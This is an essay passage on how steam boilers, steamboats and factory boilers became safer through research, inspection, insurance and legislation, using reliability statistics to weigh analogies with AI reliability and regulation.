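# How steam engines, railways, computers and the internet became safe, and what that suggests about the reliability of AI

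## The comparison between AI and earlier dangerous technologies

Steam boilers, railways and computers all came into wide use before engineers knew how to make them dependable, and failures of each killed people. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite this history because companies use AI to drive cars, write software and operate computers while it still makes mistakes its makers cannot fully predict. The comparison assumes that dangerous technologies develop in a common pattern. Use spreads first because the technology is profitable, and accidents follow because people are running machines they only partly understand. Engineers then learn what causes the accidents, institutions such as inspectorates, insurers and regulators develop around the technology, and the accident rate falls.

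Each step of that claim could be true of one technology but not another. People also draw different conclusions about AI from it, ranging from reassuring to alarming.

### Leveson's steam-engine paper

Nancy Leveson, an American computer scientist who works on the safety of software-controlled machines, made an early and detailed version of the comparison. Her paper *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1992) compared the exploding boilers of the nineteenth century with the software that engineers were beginning to use to control aircraft, reactors and medical equipment. The magazine *Computer* published a revised version in 1994, and IEEE PSES, a society of product-safety engineers, reprinted the paper in its *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

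Leveson begins with James Watt, whose engines ran on steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power for less money, but Watt thought the danger of explosion was unacceptable. After his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon built high-pressure engines. Boilers, rather than the engines themselves, caused most of the deaths that followed. Leveson's explanation is that engineers learned how to make engines more powerful faster than they learned how to contain the steam safely. They quickly learned how steam acts in a cylinder and how strong an engine's materials are, and used this knowledge to build more powerful engines. But they knew little about how pressure builds up in a boiler, how corrosion affects it, or why it bursts.

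The first remedies failed for the same reason. Engineers fitted safety valves, which let out steam when the pressure gets too high, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt when a boiler overheated, yet the number of explosions kept rising. Designers had also assumed careful owners and competent operators, but operators had little training, and owners could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), a blog post on computer security, retells a case from Greenwich in 1803. The boy who knew how to work an engine went off to catch eels, a labourer stopped the engine without releasing the safety valve, and the boiler exploded. The post, which first used this passage in 1995, describes software as still at the stage boilers were at before they had safety equipment.

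Leveson compares computing power to engine power, and software engineering to boiler-making. Hardware had improved very quickly, while methods for specifying, writing and checking programs had improved slowly. Two nuclear shutdown systems illustrate the problem. The Canadian utility Ontario Hydro had obtained a licence for a program of about 6,000 lines, which was backed by separate hardware devices and simple enough for its engineers to check with formal methods (mathematical verification). The system then under evaluation for the Sizewell B reactor in England had 100,000 lines and 300 to 400 microprocessors. It was too large to check this way, and it combined reactor control with emergency shutdown, which nuclear engineers had learned to keep separate.

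She also found a counterpart to the safety valve in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the machine acts on the majority answer. Engineers had taken the idea from hardware, where spare copies of a part protect against random breakdowns. Programs, however, fail because of design errors. Aircraft makers were using the method even though a series of experiments had cast doubt on the assumption that separate teams make independent errors. If teams tend to make the same errors, the spares don't protect against correlated failure, in which several units fail together from one cause.

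Some of her parallels concern people. A major airline gave its maintenance staff a program that made decisions for them, and the quality of maintenance fell, because the staff stopped taking responsibility. Quality rose again once the program supplied only information, and only on request. (Leveson gives neither the airline's name nor any figures, so this is an anecdote, though a plausible one.)

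She did not conclude from this that software would become safe by itself. She preferred the approach of Elihu Thomson, an electrical engineer of the 1880s who wanted to make high-voltage current safe through better devices. Watt and Thomas Edison had instead campaigned against high pressure and high voltage respectively, and had only delayed them. But she also warned software engineers that if they did not set minimum standards of competence and safety, governments would.

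The paper is an argument by analogy. It covers the history of steam engines closely and that of electricity briefly, but it has no record of software accidents over time to compare with the boiler explosions. Leveson wrote in 1992 that there had been few computer-related accidents so far, which she attributed to restraint in giving computers dangerous jobs, so the wave of software accidents was still mostly a forecast.

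Twelve years later, Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* made the claim general. It said that new technology has often advanced faster than the science behind it, and that this has always meant more danger and more accidents until the knowledge caught up. "Always" is a strong claim, and the example she worked through was again the high-pressure boiler. The paper also contains a reason to doubt that learning from accidents still works. Early in the twentieth century, a basic discovery took about 30 years to become a commercial product; by 2004 it took two or three. Single accidents had also come to cause greater losses. Engineers who wait for accidents before learning may therefore have less time to learn, and may face greater losses each time.

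### Three conclusions from one history

Some people conclude that AI's errors are those of a young technology and that engineering will remove them, just as boilers burst until engineers understood them. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, holds a similar view. According to *Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI* (Maynard, 2026), he called AI safety an engineering problem that the companies building AI are well placed to solve. The history supports him to the extent that makers improved their products through their own learning. Leveson's account supports him only partly, because the makers' first fixes failed, and she credits the later fall in British boiler explosions to high standards that Britain enforced.

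Others conclude that technologies become safe only after people die and regulation forces changes. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, states that regulation has historically come only after major disasters, and cites the 1905 boiler explosion at the Grover Shoe Factory. Lindsey's law review article *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) also draws on this industrial past for lessons on regulating AI, and raises the concern that developers who assess and report their own risks may comply only superficially.

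This conclusion combines two ideas, and either could be true without the other. A country might pass a good law without waiting for a disaster, and death rates might fall after a disaster without any law, for instance because insurers demand better equipment. Testing the conclusion requires comparing when death rates fell with when the law passed, and looking at similar machines that the law left out. Leveson reports that an American law of 1852 reduced steamboat accidents, while boilers in factories and locomotives, which it did not cover, went on exploding.

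A more modest conclusion is that a technology's early failures are weak evidence about its later reliability. Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, mentions that the first airmail service killed 32 of its roughly 230 pilots, about one in seven. Anyone who had judged the future of flying by that figure would have been badly wrong. If early records predict little, AI's errors today are not evidence that it will remain unreliable or that it will improve. The comparison also has a selection problem, because people remember the bad beginnings of technologies that turned out well and are less likely to bring up technologies that users gave up as too dangerous.

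People who see AI's unreliability as a passing stage expect failure rates to fall even if lawmakers do nothing, while those who think legal compulsion is necessary expect the rates to stay high until lawmakers act.

### Reliability, safety and exposure

All three conclusions use words such as "safe" and "reliable", which are easy to confuse. Reliability is the probability that a system does what it is meant to do, for a stated time or task, under stated conditions. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines it in nearly the same words. The stated time matters. If every hour carries the same risk, a machine with a reliability of 0.99 over one hour has a reliability of about 0.37 (0.99¹⁰⁰) over 100 hours.

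Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. (Electropedia's *safety* entry uses the term "unacceptable risk", which includes the chance of harm as well as its size.) A lift that stops between floors every week with its brakes locked is unreliable but safe, while a factory can reliably meet its daily production target and still poison its neighbours with fumes. Software can also cause harm by doing exactly what its designers specified, if the specification was wrong. Leveson gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost because of how its components acted together, although each one worked as designed. A fall in AI's error rate would therefore not by itself show that AI had become safer.

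To say whether a technology has become safer, one also needs to know how much people use it. Exposure is the amount of use over which one counts failures, such as passenger journeys, worker-years, miles or tasks. The death rate is the number of deaths divided by exposure, so it can fall even as the number of deaths rises. Suppose that passengers make 1 million journeys on a new kind of ferry in its first year, and 100 passengers die. Twenty years later, passengers make 50 million journeys a year on these ferries, and 500 die each year.

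| | Journeys | Deaths | Deaths per million journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 million | 100 | 100 |
| Year 21 | 50 million | 500 | 10 |

Deaths have risen fivefold even though the death rate has fallen by 90%, making each passenger much safer. Newspapers and legislatures tend to react to the total number of deaths, so pressure for regulation can grow while the technology is becoming safer.

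The choice of exposure measure can also change how much safer a technology appears to have become. If deaths per journey fell to a tenth of their old level while the average journey grew from 5 miles to 50, deaths per mile fell to a hundredth. Deaths per journey are useful to a passenger deciding whether to board, while deaths per mile are useful for comparing different ways of covering the same distance.

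Old accident statistics often give the number of deaths without showing how widely the technology was used. Leveson reports that in 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. The American number is 27 times as large, but we can't conclude that an American boiler was 27 times as dangerous without knowing how many boilers each country was running.

### The hazard rate

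A death rate averages over everyone who uses a technology, so it doesn't show how the danger changes as a particular machine ages. The hazard rate is the chance that a machine will fail in the next moment, given that it hasn't failed so far. Electropedia lists "force of mortality" as another name for it, and the same idea applies to people. Few people die at 95 because few live that long, but someone who has reached 95 is in more danger of dying than someone who is 40. In symbols, h(t) = f(t)/R(t), where R(t) is the probability of surviving to time t and f(t) is the probability density of failure at that time.

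NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, models a car's fuel pump that runs 800 hours a year. Under the lifetimes it assumes, about 30% of the pumps fail within five years. A pump's failure rate grows with the square root of the hours it has run, so a pump still working after 4,000 hours is twice as likely to fail in the next hour as one still working after 1,000.

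Many products follow a different pattern, which engineers call the bathtub curve. Their hazard rate starts high, drops quickly over the first weeks or months, stays level for most of their lives and rises again as they wear out. The curve describes how units of a single design age, so it is not a reason to expect AI's present errors to fall. Its early drop can occur simply because the defective units break and leave service, even if nobody has learned anything. The fall in errors that people hope for in AI would have to come from deliberate improvements across many successive designs.

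### What a record without failures can prove

Claims about safety often rest on a clean record: a system has worked n times and has never failed. A short calculation shows how much such a record is worth. Suppose that the system has the same unknown probability p of failing at each use, and that the uses are independent, so that what happens in one has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through one use is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n uses in a row is (1 − p)^n. A large p would make a clean record unlikely. The usual convention is to reject any p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, and the largest value that remains is the solution of

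(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure after n trials without one. It works well for n above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

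After 300 uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1 in 100. After 1,000,000 uses, it is 3 in a million. If people used the system a billion times a year, a failure rate at that bound would mean 3,000 failures a year. By the same rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about 3 million uses in a row without a failure.

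The bound is a worst case and should not be used as a best guess. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest estimating the risk itself as 2/(5n), which is 1 in 750 after 300 clean uses and 1 in 2.5 million after a million. They object to comparing the bound for a new procedure with the observed failure rate of an old one, because these are different kinds of number and people who compare them will tend to judge the new procedure too harshly.

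Both formulas depend on the assumptions about p. If the maker changes the design, p may change, and the old record no longer counts in full. If the testers chose easy conditions, the record applies only to those conditions. Independence is a particular problem for software, because every copy of a program contains the same flaws. A million copies running without trouble on one ordinary day amount to far fewer than a million independent tests of how the program will behave on an unusual day.

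## Steamboat boilers in the United States, 1810s to 1871

Steamboats were the first widespread use of the high-pressure engine, and their explosions led Congress to pass the first federal safety law. Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat on the Hudson in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion came in June 1816, on the *Washington* in Ohio. Over the next three decades, according to *The Future Of An Explosion*, an article in Invention & Technology, 185 steamboats blew up on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries) and 45 in the rest of the country.

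### How a boiler bursts

A typical western boiler was a wrought-iron cylinder about 42 inches across and 32 feet long, with a fire at one end and two pipes, called flues, that carried hot gas through the water. Its makers riveted it together from quarter-inch plates.

Steam pushes outward on the shell and tries to split it lengthwise. Picture a slice of the boiler one inch long, cut in half along its diameter. Steam at pressure p pushes the halves apart with a force of p × 2r, where r is the radius. Two strips of plate, each of thickness t, hold the halves together. The stress, or force on each square inch of metal, is therefore

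stress = (p × 2r) / 2t = p × r / t

The hoop stress in a boiler, which is the stress around its circumference, equals the pressure times the radius divided by the plate thickness. At a pressure of 150 pounds per square inch (psi), a boiler with a radius of 20 inches and quarter-inch plate has a hoop stress of 150 × 20 / 0.25 = 12,000 psi. The riveted seams are the weakest part because the rivet holes remove metal. If a seam breaks at about 28,000 psi, the safety factor (the load at which a part breaks divided by the load it is meant to carry) is 28,000 / 12,000, or 2.3. If corrosion halves the plate's thickness, the stress doubles to 24,000 psi and the safety factor falls to about 1.2. The boiler will then burst at 175 psi, only 25 psi above its working pressure.

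A crew that had not noticed the corrosion could use up the remaining margin by adding weight to the safety valve. The usual valve was a plug held shut by a weighted lever, and more weight raised the pressure at which it opened. With the valve set to open at 225 psi, the sound boiler would still have a safety factor of about 1.6, but the corroded one would burst before the valve opened.

Low water is dangerous because it lets the fire weaken the iron. Water normally carries heat away from the plate. If the water drops and leaves only steam behind the plate, the fire can make it red hot, and red-hot iron loses much of its strength. A period account in Scientific American mentions the steamer *Hartford*, where steam forced its way through an overheated sheet and ruined only that sheet. Scale, the mineral crust that boiling leaves behind, also overheats the plate by keeping water off it.

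Boilers often ran low on water because the main shaft drove the pumps that fed them. When the boat stopped, the pumps stopped too, but the crew kept the fire going to save time. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an economic study of steamboat safety, report that explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks.

Much of the force of a boiler explosion comes from the hot water. At 150 psi, water does not boil until about 366°F. When a seam tears and the pressure drops, that water is far above its normal boiling point of 212°F, and roughly 15% of it turns to steam almost at once. The mixture takes up more than 200 times the space the water did. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) quotes a captain who saw the *Knoxville* explode at New Orleans in December 1850. Two of its four boilers blew up and threw the other two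 in opposite directions, one of them into the ladies' cabin of another steamer. The *Knoxville*'s iron safe flew over two boats and hit a third.

### The Franklin Institute experiments

In 1830 steamboat engineers knew from experience that explosions were associated with low water in the boiler, but they did not know why. That February the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis, and the House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. He gave money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts that was already studying the problem, and historians usually count this as the first federal research grant. Alexander Dallas Bache, a scientist who supervised the work, had estimated that the experiments would cost about $1,500.

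One group at the institute built two small boilers, a glass one 14 inches long and an iron one 3 feet long, and fitted them with thermometers and gauges to test the popular explanations for explosions. One theory was that water inside a hot boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. The historian John G. Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), credits the group with proving that the water did not break down.

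The group also found that injecting fresh water into a boiler full of overheated steam lowered the pressure, and that more water lowered it further. This contradicted another theory, that the water would flash into vapour at enormous pressure. The result concerned water meeting hot steam, and engineers went on warning about water washing over red-hot plate. In an abandoned quarry, the group gradually raised the pressure in a test boiler until it exploded, with as much force as if the pressure had risen suddenly. Many western steamboat men believed that only a sudden rise could burst a boiler.

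A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured how heat affected the strength of iron and copper. The work as a whole took almost seven years.

The experiments also showed why some of the safety devices had worked poorly. Bache's group found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy in a fusible plug, and the plug then failed to melt as intended when the boiler overheated. He suggested enclosing the alloy in a tube that exposed it to the heat but not the pressure. Crews judged the water level by opening taps at different heights on the boiler, but hot water turns partly to steam as it leaves a tap, which makes the level hard to read. According to Burke, the researchers found a glass tube more reliable if the crew kept it free of sediment.

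Safety valves had a more basic limitation, which was that they could not protect a boiler that had become too weak to hold its normal working pressure. A red-hot or badly corroded plate could give way even when the valve worked perfectly. Valves also failed through neglect. In 1869, Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* still attributed a large share of explosions to careless management, and gave a stuck valve as an example.

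The institute sent its reports to Congress in 1836 and 1837. It recommended inspection and certification, minimum standards for equipment, operation and staff, and penalties for breaking the rules. Few people on the rivers read the reports. The institute printed only 500 separate copies of the boiler report, and most practitioners had no chance to learn of its findings until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a print run of 10,000.

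### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

In January 1838 the Senate passed a steamboat bill, but the House would not pass it. On 25 April the *Moselle*'s boilers exploded as it pulled away from a stop near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the death toll at 151, while Invention & Technology estimates that more than 300 passengers were aboard and 117 survived, which would mean over 180 deaths. The House then passed the bill, and it became law in July.

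The US Congress told federal judges to appoint inspectors who had no stake in making engines or boilers. The inspectors had to examine each boiler twice a year, but the law gave them no criteria for passing or failing one, and almost no power to stop a boat that failed. An inspector's only income from the work was the $5 that owners paid for each inspection, so he had little reason to be strict. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn little by looking at a boiler without testing it under pressure.

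Congress had also hoped that lawsuits would make owners careful. It made an explosion by itself evidence of negligence, and made crew members guilty of manslaughter if their negligence killed someone. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

Boiler explosions continued. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before this second Act. On 28 July 1852, the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson, killing dozens of passengers. The Act became law 33 days later.

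This time the US Congress put numbers in the law. A new boiler 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch plate, could work at no more than 110 psi. By the formula above, the hoop stress at that pressure is 9,240 psi, which gives a safety factor of about 3 if the seam breaks at 28,000 psi. Inspectors had to test each high-pressure boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to 1.5 times the working limit. A boiler that passed had a safety factor of at least 1.5 on that day, whatever its age or hidden defects. The test was fairly safe because cold water, unlike steam, barely expands when a seam breaks.

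Other provisions dealt with the known causes of explosions:

- Boats needed a way to feed their boilers whether or not they were moving.
- Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach. Anyone who weighted a valve to exceed the limit faced a $200 fine and up to 18 months in prison.
- Manufacturers had to stamp boiler plates with their name and the quality of the iron.
- Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which lasted a year and which inspectors could revoke for negligence.

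Each major port had a board of two inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers. Local officials chose them, subject to the Treasury Secretary's approval, and the government now paid for the inspections. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors, who oversaw the local boards and met at least once a year to make rules. An owner whose boat failed inspection could appeal to a supervising inspector, but could not take the boat to another board until he had fixed the defects.

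One detailed requirement worked badly. Congress required fusible alloys, and the Treasury promoted the Evans safety guard, which used one to warn the engineer of overheating. By 1855 hundreds of steamboats carried it. Bernhardt describes how government chemists struggled to make an accurate alloy, while engineers called the device a "humbug" and resented losing control of their machinery. The guard apparently never worked well, and the engineers' resistance ended its use by the early 1860s.

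### Deaths before and after 1852

The best-known death totals are not adjusted for how much people travelled. The Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848, according to the IEEE PSES reprint of Leveson's paper. The economic historian Louis Hunter, in *Steamboats on the Western Rivers* (1949), put deaths in the same years at about 3,270. Hunter regretted that he could not calculate a death rate from such numbers, because nobody knew how far passengers had travelled.

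Researchers later estimated the traffic, and Langlois and colleagues combined these estimates with a corrected list of explosions on the western rivers to publish yearly rates for 1825 to 1860. Multiplying their rates by their traffic figures gives these totals, which count passengers and crew together.

| Years | Person-miles (billions) | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
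| 1829–36 | 2.1 | 49 | about 450 | 0.22 |
| 1837–44 | 6.0 | 74 | 777 | 0.13 |
| 1845–52 | 12.0 | 103 | 1,191 | 0.099 |
| 1853–60 | 20.8 | 47 | 578 | 0.028 |

Between the first period and the third, the number of deaths more than doubled while the death rate fell by over half. After 1852, traffic grew by 72%, deaths fell by half, and the death rate fell by 72%. For someone travelling 1,000 miles, the risk of dying in a boiler explosion fell from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 36,000. The average explosion killed about 12 people both before and after the Act, so deaths fell because explosions became rarer.

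Burke saw this history as the failure of an unregulated industry, which public outcry and expert advice eventually forced Congress to correct. Langlois and colleagues dispute that the unregulated industry failed, since boats were becoming safer long before any effective law. They credit small improvements by mechanics and a shift towards boats with fewer owners, who had more reason to supervise their crews.

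Their statistics nevertheless suggest that the 1852 Act reduced explosions. They found no significant effect of the 1838 Act, but a sharp fall in explosions after 1852, even allowing for the existing trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. They estimated that if the pre-1852 pattern had continued, the western rivers would have had about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, instead of 47. At 12 deaths per explosion, the difference is about 1,000 lives.

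That estimate probably overstates the law's effect. Just before 1852, many boats had adopted the "doctor pump", which fed the boilers while the boat was docked. Glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler heads were also spreading, and the Patent Office had just circulated the Franklin Institute's findings. Some of these improvements would have reduced explosions without the law. But the law also helped spread them by requiring gauges and a reliable water supply, so the effects of the law and the equipment are hard to separate.

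The underlying records are poor. US Deadly Events, a website that compiles records of historical disasters, lists estimates ranging from 30 to 60 deaths for the *Helen McGregor*. The figure for 1830, the worst year in the series, may also contain an error, because the traffic table gives the same mileage for 1830 as for 1828, even though tonnage had grown by more than a quarter.

The counts for 1852 are harder to reconcile. The western series implies 238 deaths for the whole year, fewer than the 700 that the encyclopedia entry gives for eight months across the country. A campaigner for the law, whose letter appeared in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, claimed that more than 500 people had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in seven months of 1852, and not one passenger in the same months of 1853. He was not neutral, and he may have counted deaths from accidents other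 than explosions. But if the western series misses deaths in 1852, the improvement was larger than the table suggests.

The table also leaves out fires, collisions and sinkings. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* counted 474 steamboat deaths that year, of which explosions caused only 80. Safer boilers had removed one danger from a form of travel that still had several others. (The magazine called this the lowest explosion toll since the law took effect. The western series has 111 deaths for 1860, its third-highest total in those eight years.)

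### The *Sultana* and the Act of 1871

On 27 April 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis. Most of her passengers were Union soldiers on their way home from Confederate prison camps. Officials had recorded fewer than 2,000 people aboard, but later researchers put the number between 2,400 and 2,600. One detailed study concluded that the death toll probably exceeded 1,700, while other counts are hundreds lower. By any of these counts, it was the deadliest maritime disaster in American history.

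A boilermaker at first refused to patch one of the *Sultana*'s boilers without a more extensive repair, but gave in to pressure from the crew. According to the engineering magazine Design World, the water was also too low and splashed against hot spots as it shifted, causing surges in pressure. The 1852 Act covered passenger steamboats, although the magazine states that no uniform rules for boilers existed at the time. The *Sultana* sailed because people broke or ignored the Act's rules, which prohibited unsafe boilers and provided for limits on deck passengers on voyages of 500 miles or more.

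Congress rewrote the system in February 1871 with *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life on board* steam vessels. A supervising inspector-general now headed a single Steamboat Inspection Service, and inspectors had to meet common qualifications. Captains and chief mates needed licences, as engineers and pilots already did. The 1852 rules had applied only to boats carrying passengers. The new law, codified as *Regulation of Steam-Vessels*, covered nearly all steam vessels on public waterways, with exceptions including government and foreign vessels. It still did not apply to boilers on land.

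### Lindsey's lessons for AI law

Lindsey (2026) uses the three Acts to criticise Senate Bill 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to assess the risk of catastrophe and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Lindsey argues that the bill repeated the mistake of the 1838 Act by leaving technical details for officials to settle later. He draws three lessons from the steamboats: laws should be specific and technically informed, a central expert agency should enforce them, and they should govern how people use a technology as well as how companies build it.

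The figures fit the first lesson fairly well, since the vague Act had no measurable effect and the specific one did. But in 1852 Congress also changed how inspectors were paid and began licensing engineers, so specific rules may not explain all of the effect. A specific rule could also fail, as the requirement for fusible alloys did. The water-pressure test was more useful because it checked directly whether the shell would hold, even if the inspector had the wrong theory of why boilers burst. A detailed AI law would need tests that measure danger as directly.

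The evidence for a central agency is weaker. Lindsey lists the Steamboat Acts among laws that failed to prevent harm, and blames the decentralised enforcement of the 1852 Act, though he accepts that it made travel safer. But the death rate fell by 72% under that system. The explosion of the *Sultana* is better evidence for his view. On the higher estimate, it killed about three times as many people as all the western explosions of 1853 to 1860 combined. If it had happened in 1860, the death rate for those eight years would have been about 0.11 per million person-miles, slightly worse than before the Act. A system of local inspectors could therefore reduce ordinary explosions and still allow a catastrophe large enough to cancel the gain. The data end in 1860, so they can't show whether the 1871 Act solved that problem.

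The 1852 Act already regulated how boilers were used, though Lindsey dates the main shift to 1871. It punished engineers who let the water run low or weighted a valve, and it took away the licences of negligent ones. The large fall in deaths therefore followed a law that regulated both the boiler and the people running it.

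## Factory boilers: insurance, inspection and the design code

The American steamboat laws did not apply to boilers on land, although Scientific American estimated in 1869 that these outnumbered boilers on water by hundreds to one. In Britain, too, the owner of a factory boiler could run it much as he liked. Private inspectors and insurers began working on the safety of land boilers decades before most lawmakers did.

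### Voluntary inspection in Britain

As high-pressure boilers spread through British factories after 1800, many owners did not understand their equipment. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes attendants who put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a 12-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Recorded deaths rose from 77 in the 1830s to 209 in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Better recording and wider use of steam explain some of the increase, but from about 1840 to 1869 deaths grew faster than the horsepower of Britain's stationary engines.

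The only official inquiry was a coroner's inquest, and coroners held one only if somebody had died. Jurors seldom understood boilers and almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. (There were exceptions. Electric Scotland describes an inquest at Bolton where the engineer William Fairbairn pointed out defects in the boiler arrangements, and the jury found one of the firm's partners guilty of manslaughter.)

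Fairbairn wanted experts to examine boilers before they burst. In January 1855 he and other Manchester steam users set up the association that became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. Inspectors examined the boilers regularly and sent members reports, but members did not have to act on them. Fairbairn said the scheme was also meant to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

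Of 635 steam users invited, 271 joined. Some of the others stayed away because the association paid nothing if an inspected boiler exploded. In 1859 the Steam Boiler Assurance Company began selling insurance and inspection together. The association objected that insurance would make owners careless, but it lost so much business that in 1864 it offered a financial guarantee of its own.

Even so, most boilers went uninspected. Britain had an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers in 1870, and Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company estimated that fewer than 20,000 were independently inspected. The owners who had their boilers inspected were probably the more careful ones, so a good record among inspected boilers could overstate what inspection achieved. An insurer who found a dangerous boiler could only refuse to renew the policy, and some owners kept using the boiler, occasionally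 with disastrous results.

A parliamentary committee considered compulsory inspection in 1870 and 1871 and rejected it, partly because it feared that owners would feel less responsible for safety. Its chairman was also a committee member of the Manchester association. In 1882, the Boiler Explosions Act made it compulsory to report explosions to the Board of Trade, a government department, which could then hold an inquiry whether or not anyone had died. Owners still did not have to have their boilers inspected, and attendants did not need the certificate of competence that the trade unions had wanted. The Board published annual reports from 1884, though Bartrip notes that they mostly described individual cases and contained few general lessons.

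Boiler explosions killed an average of 71 people a year in the 1860s, 51 a year from 1878 to 1881 and 29 a year from 1883 to 1885. The number of explosions hardly changed after the Act, going from about 43 a year to 39, so the Act may not explain all of the last drop in deaths. Part of that drop comes from one bad year, 1880, when 36 explosions killed 71 people. But compulsory reporting may have added minor explosions to the later count, which would hide some improvement.

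### Why an insurer inspects

An insurer gains from inspecting a boiler when the inspection costs less than the expected loss it removes. In symbols, inspection pays if

c < (p₀ − p₁) × L

where c is the yearly cost of inspection, p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of an explosion without and with inspection, and L is what the insurer must pay after an explosion.

Suppose an uninspected boiler has a 1 in 500 chance of exploding in a year, and an explosion would cost the insurer $20,000. The expected loss is $40 a year. If a $15 inspection cuts the chance to 1 in 2,000, the expected loss falls to $10, so the insurer spends $15 to avoid $30 in expected losses.

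Now suppose the policy pays only $5,000. The same inspection lowers the expected loss from $10 to $2.50, so the insurer would spend $15 to save $7.50. The danger to people near the boiler is the same in both cases. Something like this happened in Britain, where owners often took out a policy for a token sum, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection, and the insurer sometimes did not think the inspection worthwhile.

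An insurer has no financial reason to prevent harm it will not have to pay for, so liability law affects how much inspection insurers will do. For much of the century, injured British workers had little chance of winning damages from an employer, so insurers had little financial reason to prevent workers' deaths and injuries. Around 1916 the American writer Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, listed new liability and compensation laws among the reasons owners were buying much larger policies. Larger policies raise L, which makes more inspection worthwhile.

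Fitch reported that inspection took about half of all premium income. He recommended charging $25 a boiler for inspection and overheads. To cover losses, the insurer would add $2 for each $1,000 of insurance, plus another 10 cents per $1,000 for each boiler. Three boilers insured for $50,000 would cost $75 + $100 + $15 = $190 a year, before an adjustment for the inspector's travel. Fitch warned insurers against spending less on inspection, because their losses were likely to rise by a larger proportion.

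### The Hartford company and the Grover explosion

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, was the first American boiler insurer and for 17 years the only one. Fitch reproduces a table of defects from the company's magazine, *The Locomotive*. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. They found 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. The table shows that inspectors could find many defects just by looking, though nobody can tell how many of these boilers would have exploded.

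The boiler maker Edward Meier's trade association campaigned for compulsory inspection in several states in the 1890s, but every campaign failed (Meier (1903), *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*). Legislators thought inspection would be a hardship for people who made or bought portable boilers for farms and oil wells. Yet Meier found reports of 1,985 explosions in country districts from 1886 to 1896 and only 157 in cities and towns, although the cities had far more steam power.

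On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, where about 400 people were at work. Part of the building collapsed, and fire killed many of those trapped in the wreckage. The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) reports 58 dead and 117 injured. The largest piece of the boiler landed 211 feet away.

The evidence from the time does not support the claim in City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) that the boiler was "over-worked". Inspectors had examined the boiler throughout its 14 years, most recently on 28 December 1904, when they found no defects. The records suggest that it then stood idle until the day before the explosion. Its fusible plug had not melted, so the water was probably not low.

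The likely cause was a crack in a lap joint, where the edge of one plate overlaps the next. The overlap keeps the shell from being perfectly round, so changes in pressure bend the joint slightly. The engineering paper *Lap Joint Explosions* calls this movement "breathing" and argues that it becomes serious only where the stresses in the metal are already abnormally high. A crack starts on the inner face of the joint, where the two plates touch, and can run a long way without leaking. A crack through two-thirds of the plate's thickness triples the average stress on the remaining metal, according to the hoop-stress formula.

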